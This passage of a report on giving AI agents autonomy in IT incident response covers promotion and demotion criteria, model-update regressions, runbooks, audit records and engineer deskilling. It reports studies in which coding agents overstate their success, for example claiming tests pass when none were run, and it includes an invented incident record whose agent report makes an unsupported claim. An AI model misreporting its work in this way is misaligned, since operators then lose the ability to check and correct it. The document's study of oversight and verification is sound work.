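A lower threshold catches a failing agent sooner but demotes a healthy one more often. Suppose the agent normally fails 1% of the time on 40 restarts a week. A breaker that trips at two failures in a week would demote it by chance about three times a year, while one that trips at three would do so about once every two and a half years. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, the two-failure breaker has a 92% chance of tripping in the first week and the three-failure breaker 78%. For a category with two incidents a week, neither breaker would be very informative, and engineers would have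 to look at each failure individually.

Malik also uses a global breaker, which can return the whole system to an advisory role if the overall failure rate jumps. This catches faults spread too thinly to trip the category breakers. For example, if a monitoring failure feeds the agent wrong data, the agent might make one mistake in each of 30 categories, which clearly indicates a problem but wouldn't trip any single category's breaker. The disadvantage of the global breaker is that engineers suddenly receive the agent's entire workload. The third trigger is a pattern of human overrides, which starts an automatic review that may end in demotion.

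An agent should sometimes be demoted before it fails. Zhao and colleagues would send an agent back to shadow mode if the coverage of its monitoring data changes, and keep it there until it has passed replay and canary tests again. Weber and Taneja likewise require a demoted agent to meet the full promotion criteria again and get a new authorisation.

### Six questions before raising authority

Performance figures describe what has happened so far. Zhao and colleagues also want reviewers to answer six questions about the agent's setup before each promotion.

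1. Which parts of the system, and which period, does the evidence for each of the agent's claims come from?
2. Which tools can the agent call?
3. Which of those calls change the system?
4. How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to decide?
5. What confirms that the service has recovered, and what triggers a rollback?
6. Which step of testing supports the authority now requested?

For the web servers, the first answer might be that the agent must cite request logs from the affected server in the last five minutes, since logs from another server or from yesterday wouldn't support a restart. The second and third questions often have different answers. An agent that needs only to read logs and restart programs may have inherited a tool that can also delete files. The fourth answer should include a way to stop without choosing a remedy. The fifth must name a measurement, such as the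 share of requests the server answers correctly. The sixth prevents a team from using good suggestions as grounds for unapproved action.

Zhao and colleagues want software to be able to read the answers where possible, because permissions, tools and service ownership change faster than the agent's instructions. A program could then detect a new option in the restart tool and suspend the promotion until somebody has reviewed that option.

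### Weeks for one category, 18 to 24 months for an organisation

Malik's programme at Azure took about 18 months. The organisation spent three months standardising its rule-based automation, four introducing AI recommendations, five moving from recommendations to action without human approval, and six extending that action to more types of incident. The last phase began with 12 categories of incident and ended with 47, an increase of about six a month. Malik tells other organisations to expect the process to take 18 to 24 months.

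Counting clean runs can't account for most of that time. At Azure's 3,000 incidents a day, a category making up 1% of them would produce 299 in ten days. Engineers can also collect evidence for several categories at once.

Much of the time went into preparation that every category shared. Azure's alerts were written for humans, with free-text descriptions and inconsistent severity measures, and the organisation spent three months restructuring them before it could train its models effectively. Malik also expects an organisation to have over six months of structured data on incidents and their outcomes before it introduces AI recommendations, and several independent safety layers before it lets agents act. Winning approval took time too. An organisation does most of this only once, so the thirtieth category should need much less work than the first.

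Malik's timetable may not suit smaller companies. They have fewer systems to standardise and fewer people to persuade, but fewer incidents. A category with two incidents a week would produce 156 in 18 months, too few to show a failure rate under 1% even if the automation handled every one correctly. Such a company would have to accept a weaker guarantee, keep a human in the loop for that category, or rely on limits that make a failure harmless.

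### Whether a track record survives a new model

The models inside agents change faster than these records accumulate. Cognition publishes a chart of seven models that became available in its software agent, Devin, between July and October 2026. Operators don't have to adopt every new model, but *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) points out that vendors retire old ones on published schedules, after which customers must move to a successor or lose access.

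An updated model can be more accurate on average than the old one and still fail on individual cases that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this when comparing six pairs of older and newer models on six benchmarks. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which cases these would be.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how many correct judgements of a document's relevance to a search are lost when one model replaces another. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. If a restart agent lost the same share of 299 successes, it would fail on about 20 of those incidents. Going back isn't automatically safe either, since Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of the judgements that Llama 3.1 had got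 right. These percentages won't carry over to repairs, but they show why a team should test a replacement in both directions.

For Jarmak, a new model therefore reopens the question that the old record had settled. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly proposes certificates of an agent's reliability that expire after a set time. A model change that could alter the tested behaviour would ordinarily void a certificate early, while some changes would need only a partial retest and others would not affect the claim.

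Discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful, however. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an autonomous vehicle's safe record in one setting can support a claim about its safety in another. If there is good reason to believe the vehicle will be no less safe in the new setting, the old record adds useful confidence, but the benefit levels off as the record grows. The calculation doesn't yet cover software updates. To apply the same reasoning to an agent, engineers would need good reason to believe that the new model is no worse in this particular category, and a higher average score isn't enough to show that.

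Replaying past incidents can provide some evidence about a new model. The team can run it on the incidents the old model handled, including the old model's failures and near misses, and review each case where the two differ. It should run each case several times. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites measurements in which a single run missed 42% of the cases whose results had reliably changed. The team should also check the format of the answers. One recent model update lowered scores on an instruction-following test by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under lenient marking. A tool may reject a restart command with a misplaced detail, even if an engineer would understand it.

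For agents that store notes about past incidents, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises testing the new model on the old notes, completely rebuilding the index used to find them, and keeping the original records in case the notes left something out.

The new model could then run in shadow mode beside the old one for a week, followed by a short period in which its actions need approval or are tightly limited. The categories, limits, tests and rollback procedures, which took much of Azure's 18 months to build, carry over. The count of clean runs restarts because the old model's estimated failure rate doesn't apply to the new one, though any evidence from the replay can supplement the new count.

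### The case for moving faster

Extending authority slowly can do harm that is easy to overlook. If an agent would end each hang ten minutes sooner than an engineer does, keeping it in shadow mode for 299 incidents means about 50 more hours of degraded service for the shop's customers. If engineers also make more mistakes than the agent, those extra mistakes continue for as long as the trial lasts.

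Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues at Cognition (2026) argue more broadly in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that models are improving so quickly that a company on a two-year plan could end up certifying an agent that is long out of date. They say that specialist companies, including one that Cognition's own team came from, compensated for weak models with very long prompts, detailed runbooks and custom architectures. These techniques became a hindrance when models got stronger, and engineers spent their time removing assumptions about limitations that no longer existed. On a benchmark of 17 faults in live systems, the previous generation of models scored 50–60%, while two models in Cognition's agent have now reached 100%.

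In the November podcast *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, says he would now put an AI agent on call but wouldn't have done so six months earlier.

Cognition's argument gives companies good reason to drop prompts and runbooks that hold back a strong model's investigations, but not to drop limits on what the agent may do, since a better diagnosis doesn't make a deletion reversible. Seventeen faults are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they were a random sample of a company's own incidents, a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 16% on the failure rate. Two models did get perfect scores, but one that was added to Devin later missed one of the 17. Rachleff and colleagues also report that agents still stop at the first plausible cause, so Cognition runs a second agent to challenge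 the first one's reasoning.

Dhandala's change of mind is limited. He would let an agent release fixes unaided in a test environment but wants a human involved in production. In the arrangement he describes, the agent investigates and writes a fix while the engineer sleeps, then pages the engineer to review it.

A team can still move faster. Replay and shadow mode carry little risk, so it can start both as soon as a model is available and run them for every category at once. It can also require less proof where a failure would do less harm. If a failed restart wastes a few seconds and reverses itself, a failure rate under 5% may be good enough, and 59 clean runs would show that in about a week and a half. For a database failover, the team might require a rate of 1% or lower and keep requiring approval until the system reaches it.

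Finding out whether a fix was the right one can't be hurried. Darin Pope, one of the podcast's hosts, doubts that in the next few years agents will be able to repair and release code with no human involved. His example is a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent may add a check that skips the missing value without investigating why it was missing. The crashes would stop and the alert would clear, so the repair would count as a success in a track record based on cleared alerts.

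## Records and monitoring that let operators check automated decisions

A cleared alert is weak evidence that a repair was right, so operators need other records to check an agent's work. Before the agent acts, runbooks and dry runs set out what should happen. Live traces, rate limits and stop controls let an operator follow and interrupt an action in progress. Afterwards, logs, recovery checks and reviews show what the agent did and whether it worked.

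### Before an action

To judge whether an agent should have restarted a server, an operator needs a standard for when a restart is right. Many runbooks don't provide one because they leave too much to the engineer's judgement. For *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), pairs of annotators went line by line through 92 troubleshooting guides from nine teams at Microsoft. Of the problems they found, 37.4% were unclear or imprecise instructions, such as conditions without a number. Another 27.2% concerned database queries, often with a time range fixed in the text, and 20.4% concerned data, such as an input whose source the guide didn't name. An engineer who reads "restart the server if memory is high" knows from experience what counts as high, but an agent has to guess, and a reviewer has no stated threshold to check the guess against.

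Malik's playbooks are runbooks that state preconditions, steps, decision points and success tests in a form that software can follow. For the shop's hung web servers, the precondition might be five failed health checks in a row with no other restart under way. A decision point might pass the incident to a human if three servers hang at once. The success test might be that the server answers 99% of requests for ten minutes. A program can compare the agent's actions with each part of the playbook. The assistant in *SiriusHelper* (2026), which helps operators of big-data platforms, shows where a procedure came from, so engineers can trace a bad answer to its source and correct it.

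A dry run predicts the effect of one particular action, whereas a runbook covers a type of incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe dry runs as mandatory for any Google system that agents can change. The prediction is worth keeping after the action so that the team can compare it with the result. If a dry run predicted that a drain would raise the load at the other data centres to 70%, and the load reached 85%, the team should find out why, even if no customer noticed. Malik reports that no autonomous action at Azure exceeded its predicted blast radius. But a dry run can't predict effects that its designers left out, and traffic may change between the dry run and the action.

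### From unwritten knowledge to a runbook

Much of what engineers know about making repairs exists only in their heads. Malik describes a system that turns this knowledge into playbooks in five steps. The system observes engineers resolving incidents and records their commands, decisions and checks. It extracts patterns that recur across similar incidents and formalises them as a playbook. It then verifies against historical data that the playbook produces correct outcomes. Once agents are using the playbook, the system refines it based on their results and engineers' feedback.

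At the shop, observation might show that engineers nearly always look at a server's memory use before restarting it. To formalise that habit, somebody has to find the level of memory use at which they decide to restart. Decisions not to act are harder to capture. An engineer may look at a graph, realise that a backup is slowing the server down, and wait. The recording would show only a glance at a graph and ten minutes of inactivity, so somebody has to ask the engineer why.

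*FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft in which a language model writes guides from engineers' comments on past incidents. The model may include a command only if it exactly matches one that an engineer posted. This rule is meant to prevent invented commands, but it doesn't exclude real commands that didn't help, and it can't supply steps that nobody wrote down. Among 26 engineers who rated the guides, 61.5% gave good marks for clarity, 42.3% for factual accuracy and 23.1% for completeness.

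Existing guides can be a better starting point. Mao and colleagues asked experienced engineers to revise 15 guides, then used a language model to convert each into a graph of steps and conditions. The model identified the steps almost perfectly but got about 8% of the conditions wrong. A wrong condition can send an agent down the wrong branch, so the people who wrote the guides review the graphs. Engineers still need to read the written guides, so these stay in use alongside the graphs.

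### Why runbooks go stale

Runbooks go out of date in the same way as Google's shared failover script. Suppose the shop keeps customers' baskets in its database, so restarting a web server is harmless. If a new release keeps the baskets in the server's memory to save time, the same restart will empty them, even though every step in the runbook still works and the success test still passes.

Keeping up with such changes takes a lot of work. Unnikrishnan and colleagues report that Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides. In an internal study of complaints about these guides, 32% were about missing information, 13% about broken links and 11% about incorrect instructions.

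Zhao and colleagues recommend storing each runbook with the services and versions it covers, its owner, the date of its last validation and the conditions it assumes. Software could then withhold the restart runbook from any release it doesn't cover until the owner has checked the runbook.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an agent investigates incidents but leaves mitigation to engineers. Each diagnostic procedure has an owner and a version number. Engineers can disable a stale procedure without altering the records of investigations that used it, so a reviewer can still see which version the agent followed. Before an update takes effect, software replays saved incidents with the old and new versions, and the owner must approve the change. Replay can't reproduce live permissions or timing, so the team also monitors the new version in use.

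Records of past incidents also become outdated. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent may retrieve an old, incorrect diagnosis and use it to support a new one. Diviner can use past incidents to suggest hypotheses, but only evidence from the current incident can support them.

### During an action

Google's AI Operator displays its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model produces as it works. The engineer on call can comment on each step or redirect the agent. This is most useful before the agent acts, because an engineer who sees it examining the wrong data centre can correct it without undoing anything.

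But an agent can act faster than anyone can read its records. If it mistook a monitoring fault for a hang, it could restart all 20 of the shop's web servers within a minute. If it were limited to one restart every five minutes, an engineer who answered the page in five minutes would find only one or two servers restarted. Google sets rate limits specifically for agents and uses automatic circuit breakers to stop runaway loops. Malik's system also limits how many devices can be changed at once.

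A stop control such as Google's Red Button halts an action but doesn't necessarily reverse it. If an engineer stops a drain halfway, some customers will have moved and others won't, which could be worse than finishing the drain or never starting it. The engineer therefore also needs a way to undo the changes already made. Malik's system saves a device's configuration before changing it so that the earlier state can be restored.

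### After an action

A reviewer first needs to know who acted. If an agent logs in with an engineer's credentials, nobody can tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent restarted a server. Google therefore requires every agent to have its own identity, linked to a complete and unalterable record of its actions. Malik's system records the inputs, outputs and side effects of every tool call.

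A log of tool calls can have gaps. If an agent runs a script that starts five other programs, the log may contain only the script. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes AgentSight, a tool that matches an agent's communication with its language model to events in the operating system, where the other programs would also appear.

Monitoring can also show whether an action worked. Malik's verification agent runs health checks, compares the device's state with the expected one and keeps monitoring for a set period in case the fault returns. If verification fails, it triggers a rollback. The benchmark by Fu and colleagues is more demanding. It measures errors and delays under continuing traffic after a repair, and it restarts the service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. Operators may not want to trigger a fault on a live shop, but they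 could restart one repaired server at a quiet hour.

The check also has to measure the right thing. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, in which a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched a central registry. Some agents stopped when they saw the status "approved" and never checked the keys behind it, so the fault remained. Strong attempts restored the service but left the incident marked as open. In a system like Google's, where the control program confirms that an action relates to an open incident, an incident left open by mistake might let a later, needless action through.

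### How Google turns incidents into test data

To measure how often an agent's decisions are right, a company needs many past incidents with known answers. Those answers are usually scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. Google's IRM-Analyzer uses language processing to identify what engineers did, which tools they used and which explanations they considered, then arranges these events in chronological order.

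Google sorts the resulting data into three grades. Software produces bronze labels using simple rules. It also produces silver labels, but Google calibrates these against human-verified examples and requires them to meet a minimum quality. Gold labels are the human-verified ones.

The grades matter because errors in the labels can raise or lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent is right about 90 of 100 incidents, and ten of the labels are wrong. If the agent's ten errors are on other incidents, it will match only 80 labels. If the agent's errors are the same as those in the labels, perhaps because both wrongly list the latest release as the cause, it will match all 100. Google regularly has people review a varied sample of incidents to estimate the agent's true precision.

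Google's nightly tests check whether an agent's final mitigation exactly matches the gold answer, while a language model grades the investigation, including the reasoning and choice of tools. The exact match is a useful safeguard because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges can mistake a long, complex series of actions for success. When AI Operator fails, a model writes a critique and files a bug report with an improvement plan.

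Many gold labels come from the engineer who fixed the incident and then confirmed or corrected the software's suggested record of the fix. That engineer is as well placed as anyone to know what happened, but right after a night-time outage may accept a plausible suggestion without reading it closely, and the software's guess then becomes a gold label. Comparing a sample of accepted suggestions with the command log would show how often this happens.

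### Whether an agent's own account is reliable

An agent's final report is much easier to read than its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work such reports contain. It analysed 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The software that ran each agent, rather than the agent itself, logged these calls.

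In the 5,115 sessions where the researchers could compare a report with a log, the report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. For 5,289 sessions, they also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored each list against the log using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and completeness. The average score was 0.202, which they interpret to mean that a reader could recover about a fifth of the agent's activity from the report.

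Both figures largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A reader who correctly inferred four of 59 actions and made no false inferences would score only about 0.13. Someone who reads only the report will miss most of what happened, though few people would want a summary that listed every file the agent opened. The figures don't show that the reports are false. A sparse report is also a weak warning sign, because reports were nearly as sparse when developers kept the agent's code as when they later changed or removed it.

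In 2,327 sessions with a stated plan, the further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This is a particular problem for an operator who approved the plan, because the report may seem to confirm that the agent followed it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, using a language model to judge them, but it was too lenient. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a human who checked the same claims against the logs accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusion from its count. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files for text but never run a test.

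In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked coding agents' claims by hand. Of 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Of 339 claims from cases where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted a problem, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure that the necessary database tables existed. It had changed the code, but the routine for creating the tables discarded every instruction, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

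Both studies use the same collection of sessions, so neither independently confirms the other, and neither covers operations. But the tendency also appears in other tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents hadn't finished a review. In 52.8% of these runs, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was unfinished.

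Google nevertheless treats displayed reasoning as one basis for trust. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. They argue that this reasoning, together with the control program's record of the actions it carried out, makes every decision auditable. But the reasoning deserves less weight than the control program's record, because it comes from the same model as the final report and can contain the same mistakes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a reasoning model had the highest false-success rate on one benchmark, at 79%, and its reasoning contained justifications for the claim that the task was complete instead of checks on it.

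An agent's displayed reasoning is more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. If an agent writes that it is restarting server 14 because the memory is full, the engineer knows which graph to open, but only the graph can show whether the memory was full. Google's AI Alert, which gathers information for the engineer at the start of an incident, makes this check easier by linking each finding to its source data.

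### Claims that need an independent log

An agent's claims most need checking against a separate record when they would change what the operator does next. The operator doesn't need to check every sentence the agent writes.

| The agent's claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| "I restarted server 14." | The control program's log of commands it carried out |
| "The health check passed." | A record that the check ran after the restart, with its result |
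| "The shop has recovered." | Monitoring of customers' requests over a long enough period |
| "There was no recent release." | A completed search of the right system and period that found nothing |
| "I changed nothing else." | A full log of changes under the agent's identity, including those made by scripts |
| "I chose a restart because memory was full." | Nothing settles the motive, but the log can show whether the agent checked the memory first |

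The claim that there were no releases is easy to get wrong because a failed search also returns none. Diviner handles this by storing evidence separately from the text the model writes. Each entry includes the source, the period searched, the procedure version and the type of result. A valid search that finds nothing can count against a hypothesis, but a search that times out can't.

Such a structure makes unsupported claims easier to find, but it may not prevent them. Ghosh and colleagues scored how well claims and changes of hypothesis followed the cited evidence, and Diviner's investigations averaged 80%. In a controlled comparison, adding Diviner's procedures and controls to a general-purpose agent improved its diagnoses but made no clear difference to this score. However, the version that Meta uses in production scored 11 percentage points higher than the general-purpose agent.

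Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier records. On 419 reports, it achieved an F1 score of 93%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful cases. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

### One mitigation, field by field

Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping a single record for each incident that combines the facts, the causal argument, the alternatives, the policy checks, the action and the verified outcome. The invented example below is such a record for one restart at the online shop.

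| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 03:12: server 14 fails its fifth health check in a row | Monitoring |
| Identity and authority | Restart agent, using its own account; may restart one server at a time without approval | Access system |
| Runbook | "Hung web server", version 12; owned by the web team; validated three weeks ago | Runbook registry |
| Evidence: requests | 03:10 to 03:12: server 14 answered none of 412 requests | Logging system |
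| Evidence: memory | 02:12 to 03:12: use rose steadily from 51% to 97% | Monitoring |
| Evidence: releases | Search of the past 24 hours timed out | Release system |
| Hypotheses | Memory exhausted: supported. Faulty release: refuted | Agent |
| Dry run | One server in 20 unavailable for about 40 seconds; the others at 63% of capacity | Control program |
| Safety checks | Incident open; no other restart in progress | Control program |
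| Action | 03:13: restarted server 14; command succeeded | Control program |
| Outcome | 03:14: server answers 99.9% of requests, memory at 38%. 03:44: still answering, memory at 61% | Monitoring |
| Agent's report | "Server 14 ran out of memory. No recent release was involved. The restart resolved the issue." | Agent |

A reviewer could conclude that the agent acted within its authority. It followed a current runbook, the server had in fact stopped responding, and the dry run gave no reason not to restart it. The restart also ended the harm within about two minutes of the alert.

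The report's second sentence has no support. The search for releases timed out, so the agent should have marked that hypothesis as unresolved. The third sentence is wrong. Memory use rose by 23 percentage points in the half-hour after the restart, the same rate as before the hang. If that rate continues, memory use will reach 97% again at about 04:30. The restart mitigated the problem but did not remove the fault, and a reviewer who read only the report would have closed the incident.

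The reviewer can't tell from the record whether server 14 would have recovered by itself, or whether the agent would have chosen a restart if the release search had worked. The reviewer can rerun that search immediately and consider rolling back any release it finds from the evening before. The web team could also change the runbook so that a timed-out search keeps the incident open, and add steady memory use to the success test.

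## Whether engineers can still take over

Good records let an engineer correct an agent's mistake the next morning, but if an agent stops working on a problem during an outage, someone has to take over immediately. Most designs for autonomous operations, including Google's, depend on a person doing so. Process control researchers were already asking whether people could do this more than forty years ago.

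### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong.

1. Automation takes over the routine cases.
2. Operators get their skill, and their knowledge of the system, from handling routine cases.
3. The cases that designers couldn't automate still fall to operators, and these are the hardest.
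4. Operators therefore need more skill than before but get less practice.

Bainbridge reports that experienced plant operators could move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

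When an operator takes over, the process has probably already gone wrong and may need unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training.

Suppose the online shop has 20 incidents a week and ten engineers who share the on-call work. Each engineer handles about 100 incidents a year. If an agent resolves 95% of them, each engineer handles only the five or so a year that the agent failed to resolve.

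Engineers need little of the physical timing that plant operators needed, so the skill most at risk is diagnosis. The loss may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Most engineers who now supervise agents learned the job without them, so even if they can take over successfully, that is weak evidence that their successors could.

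### Out of the loop

An engineer with the right skills can still fail to take over because they don't know what the system is doing. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty people have in resuming a task that automation has been doing, because they have lost skill or lost track of the situation.

People who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. Bainbridge describes it as the results of their own predictions and decisions, which they can use in the next decision. The picture takes time to build, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An engineer woken by an alert at night has no such picture. If building one takes 15 minutes, the outage will use up the quarter's downtime allowance under a 99.99% availability target before the engineer has done anything.

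Automation can also hide a growing fault. Suppose an agent restarts the shop's web servers whenever their memory fills up, and each new release fills it a little faster. Customers notice nothing until the agent can no longer keep up and most of the servers fail together. An engineer doing the restarts by hand would probably have complained days earlier. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for such trends and to "fail obviously". The shop could do this by paging an engineer when the number of restarts doubles, even if every restart succeeds.

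### Experiments on automation that fails

A 2014 meta-analysis tested whether people take over less well as software does more of the task. It combined 18 experiments, most of them with students, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, software that chose an action counted as more automated than software that only analysed information.

The analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better in the more automated conditions (average correlation 0.51 across 16 experiments). In nine experiments, people also had to do the task by hand after the automation broke down, and their performance then tended to be worse in the conditions that had been more automated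 (average correlation −0.34).

The effect was strongest when software went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured a takeover, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of experiments reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system. The experiments were also too short to test whether people lose skills over years. For operators, the direction of the result is more useful than its size. It suggests that engineers will be better prepared to take over if an agent presents the evidence and lets them choose the remedy.

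### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence on whether experts lose skill after using AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced this AI but still did some examinations without it. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in unassisted examinations was 22.4% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

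The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI came in. The doctors may have found less because they were busier.

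A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
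| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The last rate did not differ reliably from the first in either group. A moderate loss remains possible, since the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between.

Both studies could be right. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people go back to working unaided. Engineers are more like the Polish doctors, because they take over a few incidents while the agent keeps handling the rest. They may also lose more practice than either group, because a doctor using AI still performs the whole examination, while an engineer may do nothing in an incident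 that an agent resolves.

### Programmers who use AI

Programming is closer to operators' work, but most of the programming experiments test whether people learn or understand something new. It is less clear whether AI makes experienced software engineers lose skills they already have, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the causal evidence "pending".

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their code, seeing only the snippets in the questions, and finally added features with only the chatbot to help.

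Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood their code much less. In the final task, they did only slightly better than the other students, despite starting from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the agent group did worse. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the comprehension scores, because the tool students used had affected their starting code. Among agent users, those who pasted in the task text as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

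Two other experiments had similar results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance, but scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

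In operations, the results apply most clearly to systems that agents have built or changed. If an agent wrote the shop's last ten releases, even a highly skilled engineer who takes over during an outage may not know the code. The results also matter for new engineers, who may never acquire the skills that their senior colleagues risk losing.

### Whether manual skills are worth keeping

Papapanagiotou and colleagues think preserving unscalable manual skills is counterproductive, and the best argument for their view is speed. Engineers could not complete a manual failover in 30 seconds however much they practiced, so their time is better spent on the software that performs failovers. Without the old skills, engineers can still pause the agents and use the same safety-checked tools themselves. These tools make it hard for even an out-of-practice engineer to take down the whole service.

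Google's 2016 chapter on automation adds that people are more likely to be caught out when software has replaced manual actions that everyone assumes are still available. Over time, the functions that allowed those actions disappear. If nobody can assign programs to machines without Borg, for example, there is no point in practising that task by hand. But somebody still has to repair Borg when it fails, and that work is presumably rarer and harder than the job Borg replaced.

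The 2016 argument challenges the premise that the hardest cases fall to people, at least for tasks that a system has fully taken over. Papapanagiotou and colleagues can't rely on that argument, because AI Operator escalates incidents it can't solve, and they want engineers to focus on "novel, complex systemic risks". Their position makes sense only if engineers can learn to handle novel incidents without resolving routine ones by hand. That is plausible for carrying out repairs, since knowing the commands for a failover helps little with an unfamiliar fault, but less plausible for diagnosis.

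Kalache (2026), a former LinkedIn reliability engineer, accepts all of Bainbridge's premises in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*. Kalache argues that responders safely develop an intuition for how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth (2026) asks where engineers would get that intuition if they saw only novel outages.

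Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs would avoid part of the problem by leaving more of the routine work to people. In a Q&A published by Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Long favours giving AI read-only access during incidents. Long argues that any power to change the system that is strong enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that responders already have enough to deal with without undoing an agent's strange decision. The 2014 meta-analysis gives this some support, because people's ability to take over suffered most when software chose the action. But customers would have to wait for a human in every routine outage, and engineers who accepted the agent's diagnosis would still get little practice at making their own.

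Kalache predicts that average resolution times will fall while complex incidents take much longer. The forecast isn't based on data, but a hypothetical example shows what it would imply. Suppose that in every 100 incidents, 95 are routine and take 30 minutes, and five are hard and take two hours. An agent cuts the routine ones to five minutes, while lack of practice doubles the hard ones to four hours. The average falls from about 35 minutes to 17, so a company that tracks only the average would consider the agent a great success. The company would be better off unless a minute of a hard incident does more than about four times as much harm as a minute of a routine one, which could easily be true of an incident that stops all payments.

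Google's plan also depends on skills that it may cause engineers to lose. To write a good guardrail, an engineer has to know how the system fails, and today's engineers learned much of that on call. Engineers' repairs also supply much of the Golden Data used to score agents, so there will be fewer new examples as agents resolve more incidents. Designing limits and investigating agents' failures may teach some of the same things, but nobody has yet trained a generation of operators that way. It seems reasonable to let engineers lose the skill of executing routine repairs, but a company that still sends them novel incidents needs another way to keep them good at diagnosis.

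### Practice, drills and handover notes

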